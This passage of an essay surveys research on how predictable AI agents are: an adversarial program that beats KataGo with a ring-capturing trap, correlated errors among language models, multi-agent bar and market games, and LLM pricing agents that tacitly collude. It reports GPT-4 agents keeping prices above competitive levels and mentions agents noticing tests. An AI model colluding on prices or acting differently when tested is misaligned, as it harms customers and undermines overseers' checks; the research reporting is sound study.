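Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When this adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to win more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with less than 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them all. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

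KataGo had never needed to defend against this trap because it had trained only against itself, and it never set the trap. It also couldn't learn from losing because, like most AI systems in use, it doesn't change until its developers retrain it. The same trap therefore works in game after game. A trader whose habit loses her money, by contrast, has a reason to drop it and can do so the next day.

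Later defences made the attack harder without stopping it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developers added positions with the trap to its practice games. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but a new version of the trap beat the May 2024 program in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo's search made 65,536 visits to possible future positions before each move. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in an earlier retrained version.
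- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program beat every earlier adversary. A new one, trained with less than 5 percent of its computing, won 81 percent of games when KataGo made 512 visits per move, though only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, according to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*. A stronger adversary still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.
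- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. It fell for the same trap.

Training against opponents with opposed payoffs removes the habits those opponents exploit, but may leave others intact. A language model trained this way would probably play matching pennies unpredictably, but nobody could rule out other weaknesses without searching for them.

Such training can still make the search take much more computing. The new adversary needed about 500 days on a single high-end graphics processor before it won more than 60 percent of games against the program that had gone through nine rounds, even with KataGo limited to 256 visits per move. Foster's opponent, facing commercial language models without a random-number tool, chose its action after seeing five replies to each prompt.

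## Shared training and the number of independent agents

A model's habits matter more when many agents share them. The minority game's estimates of how many competitors it takes to erase predictability assume that agents draw their strategies independently, which a million agents running on one model don't do. Researchers call a group of agents a monoculture when they act alike because they run on the same model or on similarly trained ones. The number of effectively independent competitors in a monoculture depends on how strongly its members' choices are correlated.

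### A thousand agents that count as three

Suppose N agents each forecast a price, and someone takes the average. Each forecast has variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two agents' forecasts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If r is 0, the average of a thousand forecasts varies a thousandth as much as a single forecast. If r is positive, part of every agent's error is the same error, and averaging can't remove it. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the actual group's:

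N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent agents is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more agents barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/r.

| Average correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

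The effective number measures variance, and no theorem makes it a measure of predictability. If a thousand agents all watch the same coin toss and buy on heads, their effective number is 1, but nobody can forecast whether they will buy. If each agent instead buys independently 90 percent of the time, the effective number is 1,000, and about 900 will predictably buy. The effective number also cannot simply replace N in the minority game's critical ratio, because that ratio depends on how many different adjustments the agents can make.

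When the effective number of agents is low, a crowd can be erratic to an outsider but easy to forecast for a Predictor who has a copy of the model and sees the same news. Suppose a thousand copies of a model read the same news each morning. Each copy buys with probability 0.88 on good news and 0.12 on bad news, and good and bad news are equally common. The correlation between two copies across mornings is 0.58, so the thousand copies count as about 1.7 independent agents. Someone who hasn't seen the news expects either about 880 buyers or about 120 and can't tell which. A Predictor who has read the news and run the model enough times to learn its odds will usually forecast the number of buyers to within 20, because, given the news, the copies differ only by chance and those differences largely cancel.

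### Different models, similar mistakes

Agents' owners don't all use the same model, so the correlation between different models matters too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessers. On another leaderboard with 349 models and more choices per question, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessers.

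Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. Two accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time.

Even models with no shared training would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is faulty, good models would also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Part of the 60 percent agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from shared training.

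Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got no interview, about the same share as if five or six firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error may not explain the whole increase either.

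*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested the trading decisions of seven models in 64 market scenarios. The study removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared the remainders. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging an unlimited number of them would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

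The correlation was higher between more capable models, and a shared provider made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so the test could easily miss a small effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. The leftover part also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, which sensible human traders might share.

### Preference training in prediction markets

In preference training, developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to make the preferred one more likely. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a group of models. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer is right, and the price is the group's estimate of the probability that it is. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B started with $100 each and traded on quiz questions with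 two possible answers.

The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market picked the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone (70.2 percent). Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference training. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, down from 1.9. This fits the earlier evidence that later training narrows a model's choices. When copies nearly always give the model's most likely answer, they are mostly right or wrong on the same questions.

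The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, where models are especially likely to share errors. They also had settled answers that a model could have learned in training. Forecasts of next month's events would depend more on what each agent had found out, so the correlation there could be lower.

### Rewards for being different

Agreement on a quiz partly reflects accuracy, because respondents who answer correctly give the same answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for things with no right answer, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. The subjects were 16 language models and 301 people. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second could earn a bonus only by matching another participant, and a third only by differing from one. The models received the same three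 tasks in separate conversations, 50 times per question. The table gives the agreement rate, which is the probability that two independent answers are the same.

| | Any valid answer | Must match | Must differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the rewards. The number 1 made up 6 percent of their replies when any positive number would do, and 79 percent when they had to match. But they were much better at matching than at differing. When they had to differ, two copies gave the same answer as often as if each had drawn at random from fewer than four answers, compared with about 29 for people.

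Results varied widely between models around these averages. When copies of the same model had to differ, those of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, while those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. Models often concluded in their written reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but two copies that think of the same obscure city still give the same answer.

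Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to reduce agreement. They repeated the tasks with ten of the models at the highest sampling temperature each allowed. Agreement fell in all three tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at giving different answers. Telling the models that the other player was an exact copy made little difference on average. Having a model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement between copies to 12 percent. The models could therefore produce enough different answers to avoid one another, but didn't use that range when answering directly.

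A Predictor who runs one copy of an agent and bets on the copy's answer will therefore name the right city, colour or number 27 percent of the time on average, even if the agent is trying to differ from its copies.

### Language models at the bar

In Arthur's bar problem, too, agents do better when they don't all do the same thing. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents share a resource, such as a battery, that could serve one or two of them at a time. In each round, every agent saw recent demand and decided whether to ask for a unit. An agent gained a point for asking when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for not asking when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

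Mori and Johnson compared the agents with random choosers whose average demand equals the capacity. With three agents and a capacity of one, each chooser asks with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody asks is (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the chance that exactly one asks is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)², or 12/27. In the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9 percent, at least two ask and the resource is overloaded, compared with half of rounds if each chooser asked with probability 1/2.

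Mori and Johnson compared model sizes using four agents and a capacity of two. Under the same rule, each agent would flip a fair coin, and the resource would be overloaded in 31.25 percent of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8 percent of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson warn that this comparison is not fully controlled, because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and in how the software added randomness.

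They suggest that the agents overload the resource because they reason alike. The scoring could also explain the overload. If four independent players ask with the same probability, and none can gain by changing its own, each asks about 65 percent of the time and together they overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that. The larger models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, but independent agents would do the same if each asked 74 percent of the time. Overload alone is therefore weak evidence that the agents' choices are correlated.

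The measured correlations were low. Mori and Johnson scored the diversity of three agents' choices on a scale from 1, for agents that always move together, to 3, for uncorrelated agents. Agents instructed to be optimistic scored 2.98, and a control group that chose at random scored 2.80. The optimists asked in nearly every round, and each one's rare exceptions were unrelated to the others'. They overloaded a capacity of one in 89 percent of rounds, so a Predictor who always forecast an overload would have been right that often.

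Giving agents more information about one another can make coordination worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played a bar game for 20 rounds. Each agent that went to the bar earned 10 points if at most six went and lost 2 if more did, while each agent that stayed home earned 1. With later rounds weighted slightly less, the group earned 192 points when agents saw only the previous round's attendance and their own history, but 125 when they also saw every other agent's past choices. The group would have earned 128 if everyone had stayed home every round, and 821 if exactly six had gone each time. The agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen others do, which doesn't spread a group out if everyone does it at once. The experiment used one small model in one game,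 so the size of the loss may not carry over to others.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents running on GPT-4o on a grid, where they could walk in and out of a bar and talk to their neighbours. The agents wrote their own memories, which diverged over 1,000 steps, and one agent began leaving the crowded bar to make room for others. Yet in all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above 12, the number at which the bar became uncomfortable. Someone who had watched one run could have forecast attendance in the next without knowing which agents would attend. However, the agents had no scores to maximise, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition.

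### Markets that repeat themselves

The same contrast between members and group appears in prices. Saxena and colleagues ran each of 15 models between 6 and 20 times in a market of six copies of that model. The asset was worth 60, and they counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Fourteen of the models produced bubbles in either all of their runs or none, while Qwen3-32B produced them in 40 percent of its runs.

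In these markets, only the copies of Gemini 3 Flash all forecast the same price, which was always exactly 60. Individual forecasts from the other models differed, but not enough to change whether a bubble formed. A Predictor who had run such a market once could therefore usually tell whether the next run would have a bubble, even without knowing what any single agent would forecast. By contrast, anyone could forecast the index funds' orders, but hardly anyone could profit from the price.

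Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models. In markets made up of copies of a single model, two of the six always formed bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed market formed bubbles in 26 of 50 runs that differed only in their random seed. Some bubbles appeared early, and others followed 25 fairly calm rounds. A Predictor who knew exactly how each model behaved among its own copies would have had almost no basis for predicting whether the next mixed run would have a bubble.

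One reason is that the models react to each other. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to follow trends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each forecast 60 at first, then switched to following the trend because forecasting 60 was losing them money. Nothing in how they behaved among copies of themselves suggested they would do this.

Variety made this market less steady, the opposite of its effect in the effective-number formula. In the formula, variety steadies the total because independent errors cancel in an average. This market has positive feedback, so a small difference in early forecasts can decide whether the price takes off. The mixed market was hard to forecast even though the agents were not competing to outguess each other, since each earned money only for its own accuracy. Saxena and colleagues tested only one six-model mixture in depth, and others may be more stable.

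### Shared news and shared suppliers

Agents can also act alike because they read the same information. Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents saw the asset's true value, their agreement on it brought the price closer to that value as their share of the market grew.

In another version, every agent read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average pricing error grew with the agents' share, reaching five to seven times the baseline when only language models were trading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. Adding agents did not reduce the error, because each new one had read the same comments. Anyone who could plant such comments would know which way the agents were likely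 to trade.

Evidence from real markets is still thin. Ballestero and colleagues cite Cao, Wang and Yang's *When AI Fails* (2026) as field evidence that access to generative AI has produced a monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment on small investors, and concludes that the tool turns individual errors that would have cancelled out into shared ones. But these investors are people who can ignore what ChatGPT tells them, so the result may not apply to agents that act on their own.

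Outages also show what operators of trading programs use AI for. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 outages at AI companies with cryptocurrency trading records. On Base, a network built on Ethereum, operators launched about a quarter fewer new trading programs than usual in hours when OpenAI's services were down, but existing programs kept trading. This suggests many operators use language models to write trading code but not to make each trade. If such programs behave alike, the most likely cause is similar code, so they would keep behaving alike when the model is unavailable.

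### How much variety owners can restore

Most of these experiments gave every agent the same question and little else. In practice, owners give their agents different instructions, tools, memories and data, any of which could make copies less alike.

Giving copies of a model different instructions makes them somewhat more independent. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so the ten copies were equivalent to 2 independent forecasters instead of 1.6, with no loss of accuracy. Ballestero and colleagues gave models personas based on the age, occupation and other traits of 50 of their human participants. These personas brought the models' answers closer to people's, but copies of the same model were still much worse than people at giving different answers from one another. The personas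 didn't help different models do this at all.

Using different models helps more. In the quiz experiments, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent agents. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71 to 62 percent, which means much of the added variety consisted of mistakes.

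Each of these remedies helps, but the effective number stays very small. A million agents would count as a hundred independent ones only if their average correlation were 0.01, and nothing Begin and colleagues tried brought it close to that. People also share news and habits, so the agents' effective number should be compared with a human crowd's effective number, not its headcount. Ballestero and colleagues' participants, for instance, named the same thing 14 percent of the time though they had no reason to match.

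Tools could do much more to make agents independent. An agent that takes its choice from a random-number generator is independent of its copies, provided it uses the generator correctly. Different memories help less, since Takata and colleagues' agents remembered different things and still filled the bar to the same level every time.

Private data may matter most, but none of these experiments gave agents the kind of information that differs between real owners. A secret price limit, for instance, was enough to make the hotel's agent act differently from the chair seller's copies. If a thousand hotels each set their own limit, their agents might accept a thousand different prices despite sharing a model. But if most set no limit, the seller can learn from her 50 test runs what nearly all of them will pay.

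## Cooperation, collusion and reasons to stay predictable

For many of the choices that people hand over to agents, being predicted is an advantage, although the argument from markets treats it as a disadvantage that agents try to avoid. The hotel loses money if the chair seller can foresee how much its agent will pay, but it gains if she can foresee that the agent will pay on time, because otherwise she won't ship 100 chairs before she has the money.

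### Giving up options

A promise is useful only if the other side expects the promiser to keep it. Threats also depend on expectations, so a shop that prosecutes every thief deters only the thieves who know it does. Conventions require people to predict one another, as when drivers keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both know he would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him in return. This step, which Schelling called a commitment, makes going to the police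 a worse option for the victim, but he is better off because the kidnapper can now predict his silence.

An AI agent's owner has another way to make its promises believable, which is to let the other side run a copy.

### Checking before trusting

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company, Bobble, offers her an AI system to manage them. If the system is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble share. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal the savings and the profit. The table gives the gains in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

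| | Bobble is honest | Bobble steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted Bobble, it would earn more by stealing. She expects this and walks away, so neither gains anything.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the system's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would always be honest and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she never checked, Bobble would steal. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts Bobble without checking. Honesty earns Bobble 25 either way, and stealing earns it 150t on average, so the two are equal when t is 1/6. Let d be the probability that Bobble steals. Trusting blindly costs Alice 100d on average, and checking costs her 7, so these are equal when d is 7 percent. Alice then gains an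 average of

25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25

or $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000. A Predictor who always guesses that Bobble will be honest is right 93 percent of the time, and Bobble profits from being so predictable.

If checking costs $1,000 instead, Bobble steals only 1 percent of the time. Alice still checks five times out of six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If checking costs more than $20,000, it uses up everything she could gain, and this equilibrium disappears. Even at $7,000, sharing the code doesn't guarantee trust, because there is another equilibrium in which Bobble would probably steal and Alice walks away without checking.

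Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is a variant of this game. An agent that takes only the opaque box gains when the Predictor foresees its choice, so it has no reason to randomise.

### When simulation helps both players

Their general result concerns games where one player can simulate the other. Suppose the simulated player had to commit publicly to a single action and chose the best one, and the other player then responded in her own interest. If this would always leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game, and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, then the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is also better for both. (The proof excludes games with certain ties between payoffs.) The trust game meets the condition, since Bobble would commit to honesty and Alice would trust it.

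Matching pennies doesn't meet this condition, because Eve loses whichever side of the coin she commits to. In any zero-sum game, being able to simulate an opponent can't hurt the simulator, so it can't help the opponent.

In other games, simulation can hurt the simulator. In one example, a player called Column does better with Left than with Right whatever her opponent, Row, does. Without simulation, Column plays Left and Row responds to that, earning 2 to Column's 1. If Row can simulate Column, Column can choose Right, knowing that Row will foresee this and adapt. This gives Column the advantage of moving first, so Row earns 1 and Column earns 2.

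These results assume that the simulation is perfect and even reveals the outcome of random draws. In practice, Bobble could hand over fake code or change it later, and a capable agent might notice that it was being tested. If Bobble's system ran on a language model, running a copy would show Alice only how likely it was to steal, not whether it would steal this time.

### Telling models how alike they are

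Two agents may also be able to predict each other because they reason alike. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play this game once. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage "similar to yours", meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent had the same information. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten replies at each step.

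Many replies treated the score, s, as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 percent. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, much as they do Newcomb's problem. Some object that a player's choice can't cause the other's, so defecting is better even against an exact copy. Others answer that the choice is still evidence of what the copy will do.

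When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time. With a score, the models behaved as follows:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
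- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score.

The researchers also tested five of the models in four other games. In a three-player public-goods game, where everyone benefits from contributions to a common pool but each player does better by not contributing, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. One reason may be that a score of 50 percent with each of two other players implies only a 25 percent chance that both make the same choice as the player. In a pricing game that rewards undercutting, Gemma cooperated only when the score was 100 percent, and then only about 60 percent of the time. Low scores changed behaviour more than high ones did in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player does too, and in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other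 and each hopes the other will swerve.

A Predictor who knows the model and the score can therefore forecast many of these choices with near certainty. Whoever supplies the score can also manipulate them. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored the score. When the prompt described the agents as some percentage "different" instead of similar, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

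Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores by comparing five models' answers on existing tests. Whether the models cooperated depended only on which test was used. They earned an average of 1.73 points in the prisoner's dilemma when the scores were based on moral dilemmas. When the scores were based on very hard exam questions, where their answers differed more, they earned 1.02, close to the result of constant defection.

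### Telling models that they are playing themselves

An earlier experiment, Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), gave models a name instead of a score. Two models played 20 rounds of a public-goods game. Each received 10 points a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. Each point a player contributed therefore returned only 0.8 points to that player, but if both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

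The prompt told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. In the first two experiments it was never playing itself, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The second experiment reworded the instructions and dropped both the reminder of the opponent in every round and the request for reasoning. The table shows how many more points a round each model contributed, on average, when it was told that it was playing itself.

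| Model | First experiment, both told to favour the common good | First experiment, both told to be selfish | Second experiment, common good | Second experiment, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, telling models that they were playing copies of themselves made those with cooperative instructions less generous and those with selfish instructions more generous. Most of the effect disappeared in the second experiment. In the third, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points a round more when told this, the reverse of the first result. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 also gave more, but Llama 4 gave less. The number of players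 had also changed, so the reversal may not be due to the copies being real.

Details that shouldn't matter can change how much models cooperate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself. All the penalties were multiplied by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Cooperation rates still shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if they were described in the prompt as selfish than if they were described as cooperative.

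Han and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a model's cooperation rate as a fixed trait. A Predictor who knows only that an agent is "cooperative", or that it is facing its own copy, has little basis for a prediction without running the model on the exact prompt.

### Prices that rivals keep high

Economists call it collusion when firms cooperate at their customers' expense. Collusion is tacit if the firms never make an agreement and each expects the others to punish a price cut.

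Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can arrive at this by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run profit from charging price a after the recent prices s. After each round, the program updates the entry that it has just used:

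new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The program occasionally tries a random price.

The market in that study shows why a firm might not undercut its rival. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. If each simply did the best it could in a single round, both would charge $1.47. If they acted as one monopolist, both would charge $1.92. Scaled to a market of 100 potential buyers, the demand formula gives these profits:

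| | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $22.29 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $33.75 |
| One undercuts the monopoly price at $1.66 | $41.17 for the one that undercuts |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains $7.42 in the first round. If the rival responds with competitive prices, the undercutting firm loses $11.46 in each round that the punishment lasts. Each firm can forecast the other's high price perfectly, but the expected punishment is part of C, the full cost of acting on that forecast.

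The programs learned to charge prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the earlier price. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms, but still substantial. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, so it was doubtful that real firms would use them.

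Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. They tested two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. The first warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the second pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices also stayed above the competitive level in a later test with GPT-5.2.

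The agents tended to answer price cuts with cuts and increases with increases. To test whether they kept prices up to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This shows that planning to avoid a price war can raise prices, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

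Customers can foresee these high prices too, but they can profit from the forecast only by buying less. Someone who has read the prompts can forecast more than someone who has only watched the market, since a few words in the prompt made a large difference to the price. Normally the agent's owner has read them, but her rivals and regulators haven't.

### Traders who hold back

Collusion can also happen in a financial market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, adapted Kyle's model of an insider and a dealer by replacing the single insider with several Q-learning programs that all know the asset's value. If the programs competed fully, their trades would push the price close to that value and reduce their profits. Instead, they learned to trade less aggressively, in one of two ways.

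When other people's random orders were small and many investors traded without regard to information, the price revealed how aggressively the programs had traded. After a large price move, all of them traded aggressively for a round or two, which cost everyone money, and the threat of this kept them cautious the rest of the time. In one such market, their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, which was three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

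When random orders were large, the programs became cautious without punishing each other. A program that placed a big order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck. It then lowered its estimate of that strategy and rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the strategy was good on average. Each program earned more because the others were also cautious. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, describes a similar problem, where algorithms stop exploring too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices.

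In both cases, prices reveal less of what the programs know. Anyone else who learned the asset's value could foresee a larger gap between price and value, and could profit by trading on it. Investors who see only prices can't foresee the gap, and they rely on less accurate prices. We therefore can't infer how much informed traders compete from their number alone.

The results come from simulations in which every program used the same algorithm with the same settings, and Dou and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires agreement or intent. That matters for the law, but the prices would be equally uninformative whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

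### Rules that double as forecasts

Owners usually want their agents to behave consistently. A shop can't rely on Monday's test of a refund agent if the agent handles the same complaints differently on Tuesday. Customers want to know in advance whether they will get their money back, and regulators want companies to be able to explain what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

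Being predictable to a regulator can conflict with being unpredictable to a competitor. Fish and colleagues also cite a law firm that advises companies not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because authorities could interpret this as communication with rivals. A company might therefore want to show its pricing rules only to the Justice Department.

Some AI developers publish rules of behaviour for their models, which can also help others predict what the models will do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without running the model, a Predictor can expect it to refuse a request that crosses one of the document's firm boundaries. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and removed much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.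 This probably makes the document less useful for predicting how a model will word an answer, though the firm boundaries remain. Predictions based on those boundaries are still reliable only to the extent that OpenAI's training makes the model follow them.

Such rules also leave many choices open. A rule against deceiving customers doesn't determine the lowest price at which an agent will sell.

### Public promises and private prices

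Bargaining combines choices that an agent's owner wants others to foresee with choices that she wants to hide. Suppose the chair seller now uses an agent too. The hotel is willing to pay up to $240 a chair and makes one final offer, p. It believes that the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from $160 to $240. Its average saving per chair is

(240 − p) × (p − 160) / 80

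which is highest at an offer of $200. If the seller's real limit is $180, she gains $20 a chair, or $2,000 on the whole order. But if the hotel can run a copy of her agent and find the limit, it offers $180 and she gains nothing.

Secrecy also prevents some worthwhile sales. If the seller's limit is $220, she refuses the hotel's $200 offer, although both sides would have accepted $230. If the hotel had a copy of her agent, it would offer $220 and buy the chairs. She would be no better off than if she had kept them, so she still has no reason to reveal her limit.

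The same seller wants the hotel to predict that her agent will deliver what it promises. If the hotel has to pay in advance, it is in Alice's position and will not order from an agent that delivers only when it suits the seller.

The chair seller may even want the hotel to foresee her minimum price, if it is high and she can't change it. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He wants the owner to know about the bet. The chair seller could lock her agent's minimum at $235 and invite the hotel to test it. The hotel would find that the agent rejects any lower offer, and it would pay $235 because that is still below its own maximum. But if the hotel has already locked its agent's maximum at $205, there is no sale.

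Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a perfect copy makes both parties worse off. Two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One then protects her money with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, so he doesn't try. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100. She wants him to be able to predict that she will join the business, but not which password she will choose.

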